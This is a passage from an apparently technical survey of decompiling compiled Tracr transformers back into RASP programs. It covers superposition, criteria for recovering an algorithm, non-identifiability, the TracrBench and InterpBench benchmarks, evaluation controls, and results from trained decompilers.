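Other effects can also look like computation in superposition. One toy model has 50 hidden units and learns to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50, so it appeared to be sharing its units between functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) disputes this. The model's residual connection passed the inputs through random, slightly overlapping directions, which mixed a little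 of every input into the target for every other. The hidden units could lower the loss by correcting for this mixing.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. When the researchers moved a trained network to the task without mixing, its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple strategy. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* also reports that the directions used by the hidden units lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the mixing. This is evidence against one toy model and doesn't show that training never produces computation in superposition. A similar network does handle all 100 inputs about equally well when it has no residual connection and its loss is based on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more than the square does.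 It uses five to seven hidden units for each input, and these groups overlap.

Compressed Tracr models do not share hidden units in this way, because the matrix W narrows the residual stream but leaves the hidden layers at their full width. A function of two variables still has one hidden unit for every pair of values. The model stores its variables in superposition but computes on them in almost the same way as before compression. Each hidden unit still has a single role, so its activity is a usable clue to the program even where the stored features overlap. An interpreter that can see the hidden units therefore has a much easier task than one that can see only the residual stream.

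## What counts as recovering the intended algorithm, and how it is tested

The compressed sorting model that Lindner and colleagues trained seems to run the original algorithm with one variable encoded differently. If a decompiler returns the original program for such a model, whether that counts as success depends on what the researcher compares. Researchers use several criteria, and a decompiler can do well on one and badly on another.

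### From matching symbols to matching source text

Tracr's four-line sorting program is a convenient example:

```
smaller    = Select(tokens, tokens, LT)
target_pos = SelectorWidth(smaller)
move       = Select(target_pos, indices, EQ)
sorted     = Aggregate(move, tokens)
```

Token accuracy, the share of symbols that match the original program at the same position, is a weak criterion. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, write each line as four symbols, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with placeholders for operations that take fewer inputs. The sorting program has 16 symbols. If a decompiler's only error is to replace LT ("less than") with "greater than", its token accuracy is 15/16, or 94%, but its program sorts every list in descending order. Token accuracy can also be too low. If a decompiler swaps two lines that don't depend on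 each other, most of their symbols count as wrong even though the computation is the same.

A predicted program may fail to compile, for instance because it tries to aggregate through something that isn't a selector. A compile check catches malformed programs like this but little else. For example, a one-line program that returns its input unchanged always compiles, whatever the network computes.

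Functional equivalence is much more demanding. The researcher runs both programs on many inputs, often 1,000, and compares the outputs, though this can miss rare disagreements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes several programs that decide whether ten numbers from 1 to 10 form a permutation, meaning that each number occurs exactly once. One sorts the numbers and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts them in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that the sums are all equal. Taken literally, the first program accepts ten copies of the same number, because the differences are all zero, while the second rejects them. Only ten of the 10 billion possible inputs are like this, so 1,000 random inputs have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one.

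More seriously, two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. Weiss and colleagues' one-layer transformers appeared to sort by counting how often each token occurs. On lists without repeats, a functional test would accept the four-line program above as a description of these transformers. Functional equivalence is also very weak evidence of a shared algorithm when a program's output is constant, as it is for many of Baker's programs.

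Interchange interventions test the intermediate steps. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with its value from another input, and lets the computation continue. They then make the same replacement in the program and compare the results. For the list 2, 4, 3, 1, the variable *target_pos* is 1, 3, 2, 0. For the list 4, 1, 2, 3, it is 3, 0, 1, 2. Running the program on the first list with the second list's target positions returns 4, 3, 1, 2. A sorting program would not normally return that list, so a network that also returns it after the replacement is very probably using the target positions.

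Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the program agree. If both inputs are the same, the replacement changes nothing, so full agreement on such pairs also shows that the network and program are functionally equivalent on those inputs.

The test covers only the parts of the network that the researcher has matched with program variables. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limitation with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose one unit of a network holds 3x + 2, two others hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. If the researcher matches only the first unit, the network passes every intervention on it, because x and −x cancel. But replacing the value of just one of the other two units changes the output, and nothing in the program corresponds to this effect.

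A stricter criterion requires the same computation graph, with the same operations and the same dependencies between them. The comparison has to include the rules and functions inside the operations, because otherwise the ascending and descending sorting programs have identical graphs. Even then, the criterion can reject correct answers. If a program adds 1 to a variable in one Map and doubles the result in the next, Lindner and colleagues' compiler merges the two steps. The transformer then contains no information about where one step ended and the next began, so a decompiler that returns a single Map has recovered everything it could.

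The strictest criterion is identical source text. It counts every difference between programs, including variable names and line order, which may not affect the computation. When Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler wrote whole programs unaided, 26% matched the original exactly and 73% were functionally equivalent to it. The equivalent programs that didn't match exactly may differ only in wording or may use another algorithm, and these figures don't show how many do each.

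### Why the original program can be out of reach

A decompiler may fail to return the original program through no fault of its own. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An interpreter's answer depends only on what it can observe of the transformer and on what it has learned about which programs are common.
2. Some pairs of different programs compile to transformers that look identical in everything the interpreter observes.
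3. Given identical observations, an interpreter gives the same answer, or chooses among answers with the same probabilities.
4. Recovery means returning the program that the researcher originally wrote.

No interpreter can therefore reliably recover both programs of such a pair. A larger decompiler or more training data would only help it learn which program is more common. If an interpreter cannot distinguish between k equally common programs, it can recover the exact program at most 1/k of the time on average.

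Thurnherr and Riesen give an example of such a pair. In one of their test cases, the original program and the decompiler's answer differed only in a function applied to a count. One used abs(x), and the other used "x if x is positive, else 0". These functions differ for negative numbers. For example, abs(−3) is 3, while the other function gives 0. But the count comes from SelectorWidth, which never returns a negative number, so both functions leave it unchanged.

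Tracr's lookup matrix for this Map covers only the possible counts, so both functions produce the same matrix. Even an interpreter with access to all the weights can't distinguish them.

Other pairs leave traces in some places but not in others. Consider two ways of copying the token at each position into a new variable:

```
copy = Map(identity, tokens)

own  = Select(indices, indices, EQ)
copy = Aggregate(own, tokens)
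```

The Map copies the token in a feed-forward layer, while the other program uses an attention head in which every position attends only to itself. Each block in Tracr's architecture has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and by the end of the block both programs have written the same token onto the same directions. If both residual streams also hold the positions, their contents are identical, so an interpreter given only the stream after each block can't distinguish the two programs. It can if it is also given the stream between the two layers, because only the attention head has made the copy by that point.

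Two attention heads can be harder to separate. Suppose one head has each position attend only to itself, while another has it attend equally to all positions that hold the same token. At the second l in "hello", the first head puts a weight of 1 on that position, and the other puts 1/2 on each l. The average of two identical tokens is the same token, so both heads write an l in the same layer, and the residual stream is the same at every stage.

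| Pair of programs | Stream after each block | Stream after every layer | Attention patterns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abs(x) or "x if x is positive, else 0", on counts | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Copying by a Map or by attention to one's own position | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Attending to one's own position or to all identical tokens | Same | Same | Different if a token repeats | Different |

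On a word without repeated letters, even the attention patterns of these two heads are the same. Their weights still differ, because one head's W_QK matrix compares positions and the other's compares letters.

Intervening on activations gives a researcher evidence that recorded activations alone do not. For example, if a researcher replaces the index stored at the o in "hello", which is 4, with 1, the index of the e, the head that compares positions matches two positions with index 1 and writes a mixture of e and o. The head that compares letters is unaffected.

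An activation-only interpreter can therefore recover some variables perfectly and still be unable to determine which program computed them, even before any compression. Superposition also makes the variables themselves harder to read.

### How many algorithms fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that the ambiguity these pairs illustrate can be widespread. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it means that the data and a model's assumptions determine a single set of parameters. They ask whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability similarly determine a single explanation of a network.

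Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right behaviour on its own, and then work out what its units compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm, search the network for places that could hold its intermediate values, and test those places with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues checked both approaches exhaustively, using feed-forward networks small enough to enumerate the possible circuits.

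One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers found 56 XOR algorithms that use AND, OR and negation within the depth limit they set.

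The search for circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. For the search that starts from an algorithm, the researchers tried only two candidates, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the approach that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

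These numbers overstate the problem for a decompiler. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but a decompiler returns only a program, so the location makes no difference. They also test circuits by deleting the rest of the network, and a circuit that works in isolation may not be what the full network relies on. The result for the two candidate algorithms is stronger evidence of the problem. Both passed the intervention test on the same network, so passing it does not show that a returned program is the only one that fits.

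The networks were tiny and not transformers. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that circuit ambiguity is not confined to logic gates. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have several explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. It is unclear whether compressing a compiled transformer would have the same effect, because Lindner and colleagues' compression leaves the hidden layers at full width.

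### Comparing families of implementations

One reply to the non-uniqueness argument is to count any program equivalent to the original as a correct recovery. This requires a definition of equivalence that is looser than identical text but stricter than identical outputs.

Sun and Toneva propose one. They call an algorithm at a chosen level of detail an interpretation, and any network that it correctly describes an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are:

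d(A₁, A₂) = the Hausdorff distance between the implementations of A₁ and those of A₂

The Hausdorff distance between two sets of networks is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other (strictly, the least upper bound of these distances). It is zero, or close to it, if every implementation of each interpretation has a near-identical counterpart among the implementations of the other.

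The level of detail used to describe the algorithm has to be fixed in advance. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because each can be described as a single step from input to output. They also point out that a network could run two different algorithms side by side and average their results, in which case either algorithm would be a valid description of it. For compiled transformers, RASP's operations provide a natural level of detail.

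Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure they call Congruity. It compares two networks without first working out what either of them does:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's internal vectors into another's, and vice versa.
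3. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the same network as to a variant of the second. If so, add 1 to the score, s.
4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the whole process n times.

The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the total score over n rounds. If the networks implement different algorithms, each variant should always be closer to its own relatives, so every round adds 2 to the score and the congruity is 0. If they implement the same algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so a round adds 1 on average and the congruity is 1. Because the measure allows for a linear map, it can match features even if the two networks store them along different directions.

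Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on the permutation task. They wrote six RASP programs for it. Four sort the numbers, and two rely on counting or on finding duplicates. They then used Gupta and colleagues' retraining method to make 100 transformers from each program. The transformers had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 residual stream dimensions, and all were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between transformers made from the same program and low between those made from different programs. It also reflected broader similarities, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between them and the other two. Since all 600 transformers do the same task almost perfectly, a functional test could hardly have distinguished them.

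This is good evidence that algorithms can produce recognisable patterns in internal vectors across very different architectures. But it covers a single task, and all variants of a program were trained to imitate the same compiled model. Congruity also can't detect differences that don't affect the vectors it compares. If it used only the residual stream, the two copying heads from "hello" would count as equivalent. And a high score indicates that two networks work alike but not how they work, so a researcher would still need a decompiler, or a reference network for every candidate program.

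There is a strong case for using equivalence classes in program recovery, since it makes little sense to mark abs(x) as an error when no observation of the network could have ruled it out. But if the class includes every program with the right outputs, a decompiler can succeed without learning anything about the algorithm. The class should therefore contain only programs that the interpreter's evidence cannot distinguish from the intended one. This holds an interpreter that reads weights to a stricter standard than one that reads activations, and a comparison of their scores has to account for that.

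Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This may be reasonable for a language model, where nobody knows the intended algorithm. With a compiled transformer, a researcher who accepts any useful explanation gives up most of the advantage of knowing the algorithm.

### Collections of test models

Testing a decompiler also requires suitable programs. Random generators can produce hundreds of thousands, but few of these do anything useful. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs for recognisable tasks, such as replacing each element with the parity of its position. GPT-4 wrote 49 correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Most of the 121 programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest has 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million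 parameters.

Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. Tracr's built-in validator accepts it.
4. It compiles into weights.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last check matters because Tracr sometimes turns a valid program into a transformer that computes something else. A decompiler could then describe the weights correctly and still get a bad score.

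Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights differ greatly from those of trained models. They reason that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones, though Lindner and colleagues' caution against concluding too much from a failure applies here too.

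InterpBench tries to make the weights more realistic without losing track of the algorithm. It contains 86 transformers, of which 85 are based on Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The remaining one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, which works out who receives something in sentences such as "John gave the drink to". Gupta and colleagues start with a compiled transformer and train a new one, usually with more attention heads, to do the same task in the same way. They assign each head and feed-forward layer of the compiled model to a counterpart in the new one. For most of the collection, they then minimise

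L = L_interchange + L_strict + L_behaviour

The interchange loss applies the same interchange intervention to both models and penalises the new model if its output differs. The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention. The strictness loss, the main addition to an existing method, penalises the new model if its output changes when an intervention replaces the values of heads and layers that have no counterpart in the compiled model. In the 3x + 2 example, the strictness loss would penalise the units that hold x and −x.

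The 16 models in the main evaluation reached 100% on both kinds of intervention, and the 69 later models all exceeded 99.6%. Without the strictness loss, parts that were supposed to do nothing often affected the output.

The new weights look more like trained ones. For the program that computes the running fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weight values using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained model's weights was 6.87 for Tracr's weights but only 0.16 for the new ones. This measure compares only the overall mix of values, so it can't show that the weights are arranged naturally. However, a circuit-finding method also behaved more similarly on the new and ordinary models, which is more direct evidence.

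The researchers used the 16 main models to compare how well five circuit-finding methods rank the connections that belong to the circuit above those that don't. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues had tested on Tracr models, removes connections whose effect on the output is below a threshold. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier tests had found little difference between the two methods.

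ACDC also far outperformed edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects of connections from gradients. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a refined version of that method that averages over several gradients. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods did poorly because the gradients in their models are very small. The gradients could be small because the models were trained to near perfection, in which case the ranking of methods may not carry over to other networks.

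None of these scores measures program recovery. A method could get a perfect score by finding the heads and layers that matter, even if it couldn't tell "less than" from "greater than". The training also fixes only what each head or layer does as a whole, so a model may keep the roles in the original program while encoding its variables quite differently.

The known circuits are also somewhat in doubt, because the models follow them less reliably under interventions other than those used in training. The strictness loss allows the supposedly inactive parts to contribute a constant amount to the output. In one model, setting such parts to zero, one at a time, changed the output up to 100% of the time. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable. But in the running-fraction model, replacing all the inactive parts with their average values left no outputs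 within 0.05 of the correct value and only 84% within 0.25, a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1.

InterpBench does not settle the question of superposition either. Each model performs one small task, and Gupta and colleagues think their models have too few features to show superposition. They therefore left out tests of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating superposed features. TracrBench's models have no superposition.

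### Controls for a trained interpreter

A trained decompiler can score well without having learned to read an algorithm from a network, so a sound test has to rule out two other explanations. Its training data may have included programs that do the same thing as the test programs, or it may be good at guessing what programs usually look like.

Removing textual duplicates from the training set can still leave programs that compute the same function as a test program. When Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their random programs, only about 5% were textual duplicates, but about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on all 1,000 test inputs. Their full training set has more than 500,000 programs, so a test program is even more likely to have a functional equivalent there, although they generated the test programs separately.

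A researcher can avoid the overlap by grouping programs by their outputs and putting each group entirely in the training set or the test set. Removing programs with constant outputs would also be sensible. Holding out certain combinations of operations would show whether the decompiler can interpret arrangements it has never seen. Testing it on a new function built from familiar parts may not show this.

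Measuring how much of a decompiler's accuracy comes from guessing requires a baseline that ignores the network, such as a model trained only on the text of the programs. RASP's grammar makes many symbols easy to predict. In Thurnherr and Riesen's format, for example, SelectorWidth takes one input, so the next symbol must refer to a selector and the two after it must be placeholders, which a baseline gets right every time. A baseline does particularly well if the test supplies the correct earlier symbols at each step. In that setting, their decompiler's token accuracy was at least 68% on every test program, but without a baseline it is hard to say how much of this came from the weights.

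Another useful baseline uses only the transformer's inputs and outputs. If it produces equally good programs, the decompiler's access to the weights or activations has added nothing. This comparison matters most when success is measured by functional equivalence.

Further controls alter the network and check whether the answer changes when it should:

| Control | What stays the same | What should happen to the answer |
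|---|---|---|
| Substitute the weights of another test network | The interpreter and the program it has to match | Accuracy falls to the level of the baseline that ignores the network |
| Shuffle the entries within each weight matrix | The shapes of the matrices and the values they contain | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Apply a random change of basis to the residual stream | The entire computation | The program stays equivalent |
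| Reorder the attention heads in a layer or the hidden units | The entire computation | The program stays equivalent |

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler receives each matrix's shape, role and place in the transformer as well as its values. Since every Aggregate needs an attention head, the architectural information alone reveals a good deal about the program. If accuracy remains high after the matrix entries are shuffled, the decompiler is relying more on the architecture than on the weights. For an interpreter that reads activations, the equivalent test is to pair the program with activations from a different network. For language models that answer questions about activations, permuting the labels can be a similar test.

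A decompiler trained only on freshly compiled weights will probably fail after a change of basis. This failure would show that it learned Tracr's coordinates, but the program might still be recoverable. To check, the researcher can train a second decompiler on models with many different random bases and test it on bases it hasn't seen.

The same comparison is essential for any claim about superposition, because compression also changes the basis, makes the weights dense and drops some features. A rotated model that keeps all its dimensions has dense weights and an unfamiliar basis but no superposition, so a decompiler trained on such models is a fairer baseline. Only a loss of accuracy beyond that baseline on compressed models could be due to superposition, and the researcher would still have to check how many features the compression had removed.

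## Trained decompilers on compiled weights without superposition

Freshly compiled transformers are the easiest case for a trained decompiler because every feature still has its own direction. Tracr produces weights by fixed rules, so a programmer could instead write a decompiler that applies those rules backwards. Baker decided against this because such a decompiler would be of little use on transformers that Tracr had not compiled. A network that learns from examples might later adapt to less tidy weights.

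Compilation makes training examples easy to produce. Researchers generate random RASP programs, compile each one, and train a network to predict the program from the weights. Baker used this method, as did Thurnherr and Riesen. Langosco, Alex, Baker and colleagues also used it in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, describes Langosco and colleagues as generating RASP code from Tracr's models but doesn't give their success rate.

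In this literature, a "meta-model" is a network that takes another network's weights as input. Meta-models can also do tasks much simpler than decompilation, which requires choosing among an enormous number of programs. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, the same team trained one to detect whether an image classifier contained a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker). They trained it on about 4,000 classifiers, some of them with backdoors, and its accuracy was above 99%.

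### Generating the programs

Thurnherr and Riesen's generator keeps a pool of variables, initially just *tokens* and *indices*. It picks one of the five RASP operations at random, favouring those that are common in handwritten programs. It then fills the operation's inputs with random variables of the right type and adds the result to the pool. Once the pool is large enough, the generator starts removing variables as it uses them. An Aggregate then removes a selector and a sequence and adds one sequence, so the pool shrinks. The last remaining variable is the program's output.

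Baker's generator leaves every variable available but is more likely to pick recent ones. It takes the end of the longest chain of operations as the output and deletes every line that the output doesn't depend on. This makes programs about 30% shorter than their target length on average, so he discarded those that ended up too short.

A line's result can feed into the output without affecting it. Baker tried to limit this by drawing constants from the range of the inputs. If the inputs are 1 to 5, this rules out the test "less than 6", which is always true, but allows "less than 3", which is true for only some inputs. But one of the two sample programs in his thesis subtracts *tokens* from itself in its second line, which always gives 0, and none of the other seven lines uses *tokens*, so the program's output cannot depend on which tokens it receives.

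Both studies also discarded programs that Tracr handles badly. Thurnherr and Riesen rejected programs that caused compiler errors, programs longer than 15 lines, and programs with more than two SequenceMaps, which could take minutes to compile. They also rejected programs that average numerical values over several positions in a way that Tracr compiles incorrectly. Baker stopped any compilation once it had run longer than 60% of earlier compilations. This simple filter let him produce about 55 examples per second, but it systematically removed programs that are slow to compile.

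Thurnherr and Riesen ended up with about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, whose transformers have between 8 and 42 weight matrices. Baker started with 300,000 programs and expanded the set to 900,000 because his decompilers were overfitting, or doing much better on training examples than on new ones. Neither study tested its decompiler on handwritten programs like the ones Thurnherr and Scheurer collected, so the scores apply to random programs that passed these filters.

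### Turning weights and programs into sequences

Both decompilers are transformers, so they need their input as a sequence of vectors. Thurnherr and Riesen make one vector from each weight matrix by writing out its entries in a row, attaching a short description of the matrix's shape, role and place in the transformer, and adding zeros until all the vectors are the same length. They also tried making one vector per layer and cutting the full list of weights into pieces, but one vector per matrix worked slightly better.

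Baker cuts each matrix into blocks of up to 512 weights. A 40-by-40 matrix has 1,600 weights, so it becomes three full blocks and a fourth with 64 weights. Each block is labeled with the type of matrix it comes from and whether it is that matrix's last block. He also tried attaching a summary of the transformer's sequence of attention and feed-forward layers to every block.

Flattening a matrix makes its patterns harder to recognise. The 1s along a diagonal end up 41 places apart if the matrix has 40 columns, but 31 places apart if it has 30. The decompiler has to learn that both spacings represent the same pattern.

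Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler outputs the four symbols per line described earlier, each with 32 options. The meaning of an option depends on the operation. After SequenceMap, the next symbol is the number of a function in a fixed list, while after SelectorWidth it refers to an earlier line. Baker adds a fifth symbol for the variable the line creates. For programs of up to 15 lines, there are five options for the operation, 63 for each of the three inputs and 15 for the new variable.

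A program whose lines can appear in several orders has several correct texts, but training compares the prediction with only one of them. Two 15-line programs can be matched line by line in 15! (about 1.3 trillion) ways, too many to try them all. Baker therefore puts every program into a canonical order, sorting lines by depth, which is how many steps they are from *tokens* and *indices*, and breaking ties alphabetically.

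He chose to sort by depth because, in purely alphabetical order, one wrong operation can make correct lines count as wrong too. Suppose the correct operations are Aggregate, Map and SelectorWidth, and the decompiler mistakes the Aggregate for a SequenceMap. Alphabetical sorting would turn its answer into Map, SelectorWidth, SequenceMap, and all three lines would count as wrong. Sorting by depth usually keeps the two correct lines in place. It doesn't help when the decompiler leaves out a line, since every later line then moves up by one.

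Baker also sorts the inputs within each line. This is harmless for addition but not for every operation. For example, swapping the two sequences in a "less than" Select gives a different selector. Taken literally, his rule would treat the two selectors as the same. But he lists a Select with its inputs in the wrong order as a typical error, so the rule may not have covered every case.

### Generating a whole program

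Thurnherr and Riesen based their decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. An encoder reads the weights, and a decoder writes the program one symbol at a time, using the encoder's output and the symbols so far. They tested it on 1,000 new random programs, once with the decoder receiving its own earlier symbols and once with it receiving the correct ones instead.

| | With its own earlier symbols | With the correct earlier symbols |
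|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 26% | 30% |
| Compiles | 91% | 60% |
| Functionally equivalent | 73% | 41% |

Supplying correct symbols makes the programs worse because the decompiler may order the lines differently from the original. Suppose the original starts with a Select on *tokens*, followed by a Map on *indices*. Neither line depends on the other, so the decompiler could just as well write the Map first. If it does so in the test with correct symbols, the test records "Map" as its first prediction but then supplies "Select" as the first symbol of the program. The decompiler then predicts the inputs of a Select, so the recorded line is a Map with the inputs of a Select, which doesn't compile.

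When the decompiler works from its own output, it finishes the Map before writing the Select. The program no longer matches the original text but computes the same thing. Thurnherr and Riesen give a similar explanation, that the decompiler can act consistently with its earlier choices.

The drop in identical programs from 30% to 26% needs another explanation. If the decompiler always wrote its most probable symbol, the two rates would be equal on the same test programs, because both tests give it the same correct earlier symbols until its first mistake. The tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the decompiler sometimes chose a less probable symbol at random.

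Someone using a decompiler doesn't have the correct program to supply, so the relevant figures are the ones from the model's own output. In those, 9% of the answers don't compile, and another 18% compile but compute the wrong function.

Baker's decompiler uses the GPT-2 architecture, but he trained it from scratch. It reads all the weights, then predicts every line of the program in a single pass. It predicts each line without taking its predictions for the other lines into account, so if two programs seem equally likely, it may combine a line from one with an incompatible line from the other. Baker thought generating the program step by step would probably give more valid programs, but he ran out of time to test this.

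### Two different figures of 73%

Baker's best decompiler for uncompressed models had 774 million parameters and reached a token accuracy of 73.04% on programs outside its training set, meaning it got that share of symbols right on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to Thurnherr and Riesen's 73%, which is the share of whole programs that are functionally equivalent to the original.

| | Baker | Thurnherr and Riesen |
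|---|---|---|
| Average token accuracy | 73.04% | Not reported |
| Programs identical to the original | About 0.4% | 26% |
| Programs functionally equivalent to the original | Not reported | 73% |

A decompiler can have high token accuracy and still recover almost no programs perfectly, because one wrong symbol spoils a program. If each symbol independently had a 73% chance of being right, a 50-symbol program would come out perfect less than once in a million attempts. If errors were independent, a decompiler would need a token accuracy of about 96% to get 26% of 34-symbol programs exactly right. (Thurnherr and Riesen's programs have 20 to 48 symbols, and 34 is the middle of that range.) Errors are not really independent, so these figures give only a rough idea of how far apart the two decompilers are.

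Baker's other sample program shows how easily a decompiler can get symbols right. It has seven lines and therefore 35 symbols. Seven are the names of the new variables, which count upwards from v1 if the last line's result is numbered like the rest. Another six are placeholders for unused inputs, which follow from the operation. A decompiler that identified every operation but none of the actual inputs or functions would get 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 symbols right, or 57%.

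The correct symbols were spread across most programs. Baker's decompiler got more than half the symbols right in 95.4% of programs, but more than 90% right in only 13.27%. It seems to have learned the general outline of most programs but not the details. Even on its training examples, it reproduced only about 10% of programs exactly.

It is not clear why Thurnherr and Riesen did so much better with fewer training programs. Baker's programs could be longer, his decompiler could not use its earlier predictions, and he fed in the weights differently. The format of his programs is probably not the main obstacle, because another network he trained to compress programs in this format and reconstruct them got 94% of the symbols right.

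A larger decompiler alone would probably not have been enough. The 125-million- and 377-million-parameter versions both overfitted when trained on 300,000 programs. The 774-million-parameter version overfitted only slightly with 900,000 programs, and it improved further when Baker included programs with numerical inputs. Adding noise to the weights and randomly leaving out 30% of the input reduced overfitting but did not noticeably improve the results.

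### Why Map operations are hard to find

Baker looked at individual predictions and found that Maps caused the most trouble. In one typical example, the decompiler missed three Maps, and in another it predicted one Map where the program had four.

The main reason is the way Tracr combines feed-forward layers. Suppose a program counts matching letters with a SelectorWidth and, independently, uses a Map to label each letter as a vowel or a consonant. Both operations need hidden units, and if they fall in the same layer, Tracr places the two sets of units side by side in one pair of matrices. The decompiler receives one pair of matrices whether the layer contains both operations or only the SelectorWidth, so it has to detect the second operation from the matrix entries.

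The weights still contain the information in this case. The units for counting read the result of an attention head, the units for labelling read the letter directions, and the two sets write to different directions. A person could separate them by looking at the matrices, so a better decompiler should be able to as well. The information is lost only when Tracr merges two consecutive Maps into one.

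Identifying the function inside a Map is also difficult, and sometimes impossible. Baker's generator can compare a variable with a constant using "less than" or "at most". If the variable takes the whole numbers 1 to 5, "less than 3" and "at most 2" are both true for 1 and 2 and false for the rest, so they give the same lookup table, as in the abs(x) example. The scoring still counts choosing the other function as an error. This may explain some of the predictions with 95% token accuracy, where the only mistake was often the wrong function.

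### What the decompilers get from the weights

A decompiler with no access to the network could not tell test cases apart, so it could do no better than give the most common program every time. Neither study reports this baseline, but Thurnherr and Riesen's analysis of 10,000 of their programs puts an upper limit on its score.

About 5% of those programs have the same text as another in the sample, so no single text can match more than about 5% of them. Similarly, about 60% share their function with another program, so no single function can match more than about 60%. The second limit is very generous, since reaching it would require that entire 60% to compute the same function. The decompiler's 26% identical and 73% equivalent programs exceed both limits, which is good evidence that it uses its input. Baker's token accuracy has no comparable limit, because many symbols are predictable on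 their own.

Either decompiler could still be relying on the architecture, or on general statistics of the weights, more than on how the weights are arranged. Atkinson's experiments with image classifiers suggest this concern is realistic. He retrained part of a small classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise a different randomly chosen type of object, and trained a meta-model to name the object from the weights. He then shuffled the classifiers' neurons without moving their connections, which should have destroyed what the classifiers had learned. Shuffling one layer lowered the meta-model's accuracy but left it much better than chance, and shuffling more layers lowered it further. The meta-model was therefore relying partly on general statistics of the weights. Neither Baker nor Thurnherr and Riesen report a similar test.

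Atkinson also improved his meta-model by adding copies of the classifiers with reordered neurons to its training data. Reordering neurons together with their connections leaves a classifier's behaviour unchanged. The correct object was then among the meta-model's ten best guesses in 86.2% of cases, up from 47%. Baker wanted to do something similar with transformers but did not have time. It would be worth trying, because Tracr arranges hidden units in a regular order that a decompiler could come to depend on.

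Programs in the training set that compute the same function as a test program could also have inflated Thurnherr and Riesen's 73%. Scoring the test programs with such an equivalent separately from those without one would show by how much.

### The size of the decompiler

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it decompiles. Its dimensions suggest that it has about 30 million parameters, so the transformers would have around 30,000. At the same ratio, a language model with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion. The researchers say applying the method to large models will remain impossible unless the ratio falls substantially.

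They haven't shown that the decompiler needs to be this large, though. Their best version had four encoder layers, four decoder layers and 512-dimensional vectors, each the smallest value they tried, so a smaller decompiler might have worked just as well.

A larger subject would also have a longer program, and RASP is not easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen note that a person can need several minutes to understand even a program of 5 to 12 lines.

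## Trained decompilers on compressed and retrained transformers

Baker also trained decompilers on two harder kinds of transformer that he made from compiled ones. His compressed models keep Tracr's layers but store their results in half as many dimensions. His "natural" models start from random weights and are trained to imitate a compiled model. The share of correct symbols fell from 73% for freshly compiled models to 66% for compressed and 60% for natural ones, but superposition was only one of several differences between the three experiments.

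### What the decompiler received

Before Baker gave a compressed model to the decompiler, he built the D × d compression matrix W into the weights:

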